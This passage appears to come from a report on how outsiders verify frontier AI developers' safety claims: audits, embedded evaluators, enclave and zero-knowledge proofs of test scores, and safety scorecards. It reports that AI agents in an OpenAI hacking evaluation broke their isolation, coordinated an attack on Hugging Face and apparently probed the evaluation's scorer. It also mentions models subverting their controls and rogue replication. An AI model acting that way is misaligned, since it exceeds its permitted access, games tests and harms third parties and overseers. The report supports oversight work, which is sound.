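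They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The fee is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 came to about $1 million every 15 minutes. Protecting trade secrets and freeing engineers to answer questions may be harder.

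Some of the people who proposed this scheme work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in seeing it succeed. But the scheme also requires auditors to state what they could not have detected, which is useful whoever proposes it. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor is supposed to draw an unfavourable conclusion. Similarly, financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

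### What completed checks have found

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that covered automated AI research, sabotage and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions and the final candidates for release, but none had continuous access for more than three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks at about 2 hours 17 minutes. It concluded, in agreement with OpenAI, that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model, which makes the evaluation a limited check by the later scheme's standards.

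Evaluators with more time and data have been able to disagree with developers on specific points. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated a faster acceleration than the company had reported. Apollo Research had three days and could neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment. These are only two cases, but an evaluator plausibly needs time to find grounds for an objection, so a short check that finds nothing adds little support to the developer's claim.

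METR has also checked a company's account of events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR published a brief independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports from OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI.

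METR confirmed OpenAI's central claim that its agents had carried out the attack. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers. The counts are probably more reliable than the motive, which METR had to infer from the agents' behavior and written reasoning.

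OpenAI could not easily have hidden this attack, because the victim had its own records and disclosed it first. But an investigator needs records from OpenAI to examine the agents' reasoning, and would have trouble noticing if some were missing.

An investigation of one incident also can't show how many others there were. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Checking that number would require OpenAI's complete incident log and a definition of what counts as an incident.

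### What companies do with the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines whether developers act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the Harvard research centre collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

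The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86%).

Companies may have acted on some of the 154. In this study, a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts the same as one that did nothing. If a third of the 154 led to unannounced fixes, the true response rate would be about 42%, three times the documented 14%. Companies can also have good reason not to announce a fix when describing it would help attackers. The study's firmest result is that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company responded, so a developer's claim that it acts on outside findings is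 mostly another self-report.

Casper and his colleagues found documented uptake in policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance. (Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more outside scrutiny.) Financial audits already have such a procedure, in which an auditor who finds a material error can refuse to sign a clean opinion until the company corrects it. AI evaluators usually have no equivalent approval to withhold.

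### Who pays and who may publish

AI evaluators usually have a stake in staying on good terms with the developers they assess, even when no fee is involved. METR gets early access to models and free computing power from developers, and says that it does not otherwise take payment. It has disclosed that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. An organisation that studies unreleased models needs developers to keep giving it access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

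Other evaluators have more obvious commercial ties. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms as part of a business relationship, and the press releases did not mention the potential conflict. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture could meet that condition and still have a financial interest in its relationship with Anthropic.

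Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and is one of OpenAI's new assessors, reportedly turned down an offer to join the company outright. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, although it is still awkward to criticise a possible future buyer.

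Publication rights matter as much as payment, because a developer that controls publication can keep findings from readers. The Future of Life Institute compared the terms developers gave outside testers for their 2025 models.

| Developer | Longest continuous access | Least restricted version | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
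| OpenAI | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Evaluators may freely publish tests of the released model; work done before release needs approval |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 5 weeks | Ordinary model with filters off | The company's own experts rate the results and write the reports |
| xAI | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
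| Z.ai | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Evaluators may publish without approval after release |

Much of this information came from the companies' answers to a survey, so the terms of outside testing are also partly self-reported. xAI's five weeks for evaluators look generous, but it did not name them, so outsiders cannot confirm the figure with them. Google DeepMind didn't name its evaluators either, and paid them for their time. Z.ai's terms appear the least restrictive, but its named evaluator is an academy under a Chinese government ministry. The institute found no information about external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

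OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report went into its system cards. METR published its full GPT-5 report separately, so readers could compare it with the system card. When an evaluator publishes nothing of its own, readers have only the developer's summary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

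Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on 15 October 2026, that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

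Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It may ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, but METR may describe the removals and say whether it thinks they are justified. METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but may publish without approval. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

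These terms are better than the ones METR had for its earlier review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Redactions can still leave readers with little to check, as they did when METR assessed the acceleration of Anthropic's AI research.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic because the company invited it.

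OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of its models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

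Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may interview only employees OpenAI has approved, though it can propose others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

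Apollo also can't publish information from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a safety monitor for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

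The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and would do little harm at an honest company, but at a dishonest one it would suppress the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. The need for approval adds to this problem, because an employee with bad news may not want OpenAI to know that she talked to Apollo.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well they capture deception and other misbehaviour. The staff may read many transcripts and use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. It controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of non-public information.

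But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the released models behaved well and an internal one behaved badly, the public report would be favourable. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version, so someone outside the company's management would know about the bad results. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much this restriction could matter, since METR got a higher estimate than the company because it included unreleased models.

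Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he is right. METR's work at Anthropic already has several features of AAL-2, while OpenAI's assessors have much of the technical evidence but less freedom than METR to follow it up.

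Full access can bring auditors too close to the company's staff. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also said that people who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise them. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against this, but METR's embedded team had only just started. Giving auditors fixed terms and rotating them would reduce the risk, but it would also repeatedly remove people who had learned where to look.

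OpenAI's assessors have not yet reported. Transluce has promised to state what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but has not yet agreed the terms with OpenAI.

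## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of test results

Readers of an embedded evaluator's report still have to trust the evaluator. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust for one kind of claim, a test score.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has written 300 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and a developer announces that its new model answered 36 of them correctly, or 12%. The developer won't release the model's weights, and the evaluator won't release her questions, because the developer could train on them. The public wants to know that the 12% came from this model and these questions.

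### Fixing the model and the questions

A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or a terabyte of model weights. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

Before the test, the developer can publish a hash of its weights and the evaluator can publish a hash of her questions, which are known as hash commitments. If she reveals the questions a year later, anyone can hash them again and see whether she changed any. A public log that nobody can edit records when each hash was published.

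Short secrets need more care. If the developer committed to its score this way, a reader could hash all 301 possible scores and look for the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the score before hashing and keep the string secret until the reveal.

Hash commitments prevent later substitutions, but they don't show that anyone ran the test. A developer could commit to one model, test another and report the result as the first model's.

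### Running the test in an enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests in one. For the biology questions, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
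2. The enclave starts, and the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation against the published software. Each then encrypts its files so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases only the total. A second attestation ties the score of 36 to the hashes of the model and the test.
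5. The attestation goes into a public log, where anyone can check the signature.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on an ordinary graphics chip, and produced 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202. If each of the 300 biology questions took 200 tokens, the test would take about nine hours and cost $3.50. Most of the extra cost came from the enclaves' use of ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as little as five times with graphics chips that support enclaves, but at the time such enclaves could not span several chips, as the largest models require.

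The model also had to be compressed to fit into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full model. An enclave can attest that it made the compressed version from the full model, but the score still applies only to the compressed version. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a similar drop would make the full model look safer than it is.

Anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what it guarantees for its H100 chip, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That exception is serious if a developer runs the test in its own data centre, where it has physical access to the chip. Using a cloud company's machine would be better, although Amazon, which made the prototype's enclaves, has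 a large stake in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware. Someone would then have to break every enclave to forge a result, but breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the model's weights.

### Proving the score without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers they used. The proof relies on mathematics, so a verifier doesn't have to trust a manufacturer, as they would with a hardware enclave.

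Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare

A(Br) with Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, and each entry of r comes from p equally likely values, the check misses the error with a probability of at most 1/p. The developer must commit to C before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel out. Zero-knowledge systems run more elaborate checks of this kind on committed and masked numbers, so the checker never sees the weights.

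South, Camuto and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). They generated a proof of the model's output on each test item, then combined the proofs into one certificate tied to a hash of the model's weights. The test inputs were public, and the models were small.

The developer must commit to its model before seeing the test questions, because otherwise it could build a model to suit them and its proof would still be valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an earlier protocol by Kang and colleagues in which the developer commits to its model and the evaluator commits to her questions. She then reveals the questions, and the developer must prove the promised accuracy or lose a deposit. Even then, the protocol offers no formal guarantee about accuracy on other questions.

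This protocol protects the model's weights better than the test questions. The developer needs the questions to run its model on them, so they are no longer secret after the first test. An enclave keeps the questions hidden from the developer, so the evaluator can reuse them.

### The largest proofs so far

FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source code on 2 November 2026, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. This appears to be the largest demonstration with published timings. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, a 2025 paper, might rival it because it describes a provable version of DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek has released models larger than Maverick. However, translating a model into provable form is a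 smaller achievement than proving a complete run of it.

Progress has been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens take it roughly nine seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved much longer replies than FlashProve can, from models with about 30 billion parameters.

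| Prototype | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Trust in the chip's maker |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Does not keep the weights secret |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary processing | 1,024 tokens per request |

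Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

FlashProve's default proof covers only one token of a reply, which is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. If each of the 300 biology questions filled the 1,024-token window, one H100 chip could prove all the answers in about 47 minutes, after taking 39 minutes to compute a commitment to the weights. The proofs would take up 5.6 gigabytes, and an ordinary processor could check them in about 85 minutes. The evaluator could then mark the proven answers herself. A developer could manage that, but a long hacking test, in which a model may use tools for hours, wouldn't fit into 1,024 tokens.

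The mathematical guarantee also depends on the software implementing the protocol correctly. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the protocol's security. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). None of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined in September sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

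### Whether customers get the tested model

Ordinary AI services use floating-point arithmetic, which can round differently depending on the chip and the other requests it is handling. FlashProve and Sable need exact results, so they prove what an integer version of the model does. The two versions often choose different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version's preferred token at every position.

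Converting a model to an integer version seems to change its test scores less than its individual replies. Solberg found that the integer version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. At that rate, if each token were independent, only about 23% of ten-token passages would match completely. But the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test. A proven score is therefore decent evidence about the original model, but customers could verify their own replies exactly only if the company served them the integer version.

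In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the integer version by checking random blocks of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding. These checks are looser, and at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song's full proof of a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is far from frontier scale.

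Where the tested and served versions are the same, customers can compare the hash of the model behind a reply with the hash in the test certificate. They need to get the certificate's hash from someone other than the service they are checking, as Ticong points out. Proving every reply would take too much computation, but random checks could work. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would add less than a tenth to the computation needed to process the prompts. If a provider secretly used another model for 5% of its replies, the chance that 100 random checks would all miss it is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). The provider must not know which replies will be checked until it has sent them.

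An evaluator who holds the model's weights, as a government institute might, can use a method that requires less computation. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

A company's commitment would also have to cover the model's filters and hidden instructions, which can change while the weights stay the same. Customers can't check a model that the company uses only internally, since they never receive its replies.

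### Committing to a test plan

An enclave will sign a test's score whether or not the test is valid, so people still have to judge the test itself.

Certificates also don't stop a developer from publishing only the best of five runs. A public log helps only if every result reaches it. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block communication, so whoever controls the machine might be able to cut the connection before an unwelcome score reaches the log.

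Committing to a plan before the first run makes such gaps visible. The developer and the evaluator publish hashes of the model, the questions and the harness. They also state in plain text the number of runs (say, five), how they will score refusals, which average score would cause concern and when the results are due. The enclave includes the run number in each attestation. If the log shows only runs 1, 2, 4 and 5, everyone can see that run 3 is missing, and the plan can count a missing run against the developer. A run may fail for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, so the plan should allow a repeat if the log records the failed attempt.

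The developer could still register twenty sealed plans and open only the one that turned out well, so the log has to show how many plans exist for each model, and each release should have one main plan. The developer could also rehearse in private and submit whichever version of the model did best. Secret questions prevent an exact rehearsal, but the developer can practise on similar ones.

Since 2005, medical journals have asked researchers to register drug trials in advance for much the same reason. But registration can't reveal a test that a developer ran and never registered, so someone other than the developer has to decide which tests are compulsory.

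### Proofs of computing use

Similar tools could check how much computing a developer did. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a company carried out each step of a training run on data it had committed to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes having a verifier hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that it can later require the developer to account for that traffic. This would make it harder to hide or invent a computing job, provided the verifier knew about all the developer's data centres.

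Suppose a developer runs two training jobs of 10,000 chip-hours each, with the same program and the same starting model. One teaches the model to refuse questions about pathogens, and the other teaches it to sound friendlier. Both can involve exactly the same number of calculations. A proof would confirm the 10,000 chip-hours for each, but the total would not show which job was for safety.

An auditor could learn more if the developer let her read the committed training data. She would recognise the pathogen questions at once, but she would still need an agreed definition of safety spending to classify dual-purpose training.

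Cryptographic commitments can at least prevent a developer from relabelling jobs later. The developer could commit to a label, such as "safety" or "product", when each job starts. If the proofs showed a million chip-hours in total and 60,000 under "safety", readers would know that the company had labelled 6% of its computing that way at the time. An auditor could examine the jobs behind a random sample of those 60,000 chip-hours and judge whether the labels were fair.

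## How public scorecards and shared benchmarks produce their scores

Public scorecards grade AI companies on safety, giving one a C+ and another an F, for example. Many more people will read these grades in a newspaper than will ever sample a developer's computing jobs or check a cryptographic proof. The scorecards' organisers work mostly from what the companies have chosen to publish or tell them.

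### From 37 indicators to a C+

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, which are narrow topics such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

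The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, policies, research papers, interviews and news reports. In April they also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that developers seldom make public. They sorted the evidence and survey responses into grading sheets, which they gave to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance.

Each expert reads the evidence for a domain, decides which indicators matter most, and gives every company a single letter grade for that domain, without scoring the 37 indicators individually. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

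If five reviewers grade a company's governance B, B, C, C and D, the domain score is (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.2. A sixth of that, about 0.37, goes into the overall score.

| Company | Score | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
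| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Differences in the second decimal place mean very little. Not every expert graded every domain. If three of them graded one domain, and one had given Alibaba Cloud a C instead of a C-, its overall score would have risen by about 0.017 (0.3 ÷ 3 experts ÷ 6 domains), enough to overtake Z.ai. The letter grades are just as sensitive near a boundary. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the institute's report gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. Anthropic leads Mistral by 2.33 points, so almost no change of mind by one reviewer would erase its lead.

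The six domains count equally toward the total, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has only four. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, an existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator. The institute lets its experts set the weights within each domain so that they can emphasise what they consider critical, but concedes that this makes the grading less consistent.

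### Whose word the reviewers took

The evidence behind the indicators varies a lot in how far it depends on the company.

| Indicator | Main evidence | Who produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Safety benchmark | Models' answers to standard test questions | Stanford researchers |
| Signing the EU's code of practice | List of signatories | Public record that anyone can check |
| Major safety incidents | News reports and lawsuits | Journalists and claimants, whose allegations may be disputed |
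| Dangerous capability evaluations | System cards | Mostly the company |
| Internal monitoring of models | Company documents and survey answers | Mostly the company |

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark results from outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' own claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation.

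Averaging seven reviewers' scores limits the effect of one unusually harsh expert, but it doesn't correct errors in the grading sheets, because all seven read the same ones. If a developer reported a 2% failure rate when the true rate was 10%, every reviewer would see the 2% figure.

A company can lose marks for being candid. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models. It said the testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which the reviewers criticised. Other developers, which didn't disclose this information to the institute, may do the same or worse.

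Two of the indicators concern the institute itself. Companies get credit for completing its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might reject that statement. Neither indicator reveals much about how a company tests its models, though their effect on the overall score is probably small because they are two of ten indicators in one domain.

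### Disagreement and missing answers

Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh. Its conduct surely explains some of the drop, because reviewers cited reports of people using its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But without xAI's survey answers, reviewers also had less evidence in its favour, and the published grades don't show how much each factor contributed.

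The experts had no common rule for missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. If one reviewer treats silence as failure and gives an F, and another treats it as an unknown and gives a C, the average is a D, a grade neither reviewer gave.

Readers can't see such splits, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 1.0 from seven reviewers could mean seven Ds, or it could mean five Fs, a B and an A. In the first case the experts agree that the company is weak. In the second they disagree so much that the average is almost useless. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. (Discarding the extremes, as a trimmed average does, would limit the influence of an outlier but would hide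 the disagreement too.)

The scores also depend on which experts are chosen. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator rates how companies engage with such regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it accepts that their backgrounds affect their judgement. A panel drawn from aviation safety or corporate auditing, for example, might well rank the companies differently.

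### A hundred questions about disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) leaves much less to the scorer's discretion. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on. The index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, with one point for each yes. Of the questions, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

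The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports that addressed each question, compared with 14 the year before. The team wrote reports for another six from public documents, because those developers were too important to leave out. The remaining ten didn't take part. One said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

Two team members scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Most answers earn no points, so scorers would often agree by chance. Two scorers who each gave points to a random third of the answers would agree 56% of the time. The actual rate is well above that and higher than in either earlier edition.

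Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to respond, which often led to longer exchanges. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers to 18.9 questions and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Some gains came from correcting the team's oversights, and others came from new disclosures. The Future of Life Institute describes no process for replying to draft grades, so the companies it grades have to make their case beforehand.

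The right of reply improves accuracy but also favours companies with time to spare. Developers that wrote their own reports scored about twice as much as those whose reports the scoring team wrote. The first group may simply be more open, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six questions about inherently public things, such as downloadable weights, which the team could find without help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so a good part of the overall difference probably comes from who wrote the report.

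Searches for company documents can also miss information. For the six companies without their own reports, the team built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude to search alongside the human researchers. The agent found additional information on 8 to 17 questions per company and missed information that people had found on 4 to 16. People checked everything it found. Without this second search, some companies would have appeared to disclose less than they did.

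### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. (The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and for Meta, 31 and 28. Only the higher ones fit the published average.)

Much of the fall in scores comes from changes in the test. Only nine questions are unchanged since 2024, 55 are new, and the team rewrote, split or merged others. The team also made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

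The set of companies scored also changed. For eight companies that took part in both years, the paper gives enough figures to calculate both scores. Their average fell from about 53 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, a drop of 6 points rather than 17. Within that group, IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37.

Some companies did become less open on questions that stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

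The index scores companies on whether they disclose information, and the scorers don't check that it is true. IBM reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the main training run and later training. The scorers could confirm that IBM had given a cost, but they didn't see any invoices, and a figure of $5 million would have earned the same point. Companies can also earn a point for disclosing how they divide their computing power among their teams, which is closely related to safety spending. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer (which sells AI to businesses) earned that point, and nobody outside those companies audited the split.

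Measuring disclosure is still worthwhile because journalists, former employees and auditors can contradict a published figure, but can do little when a company publishes nothing. A low score doesn't prove bad conduct. Anthropic answered 27 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some details, though they are also convenient for the companies.

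### Grading promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded what companies had promised. The study, done for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard.

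Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. They look low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that no AI developer has reached. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would score 54%. That is a more useful target than 100% because every provision it requires has already been written by someone in the industry.

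Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check and dispute any of them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It could have scored well without any favouritism, because an organisation that helps write a framework will naturally recommend the practices it later looks for.

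The study credits commitments even if the company doesn't keep them. For example, xAI's framework kept its credit for promising to share evaluation results even though the company later released Grok 4 without a system card. A company that is careful in practice but documents little of it in its framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept both problems but defend the method, arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly because a framework exists partly to let outsiders hold the company to account.

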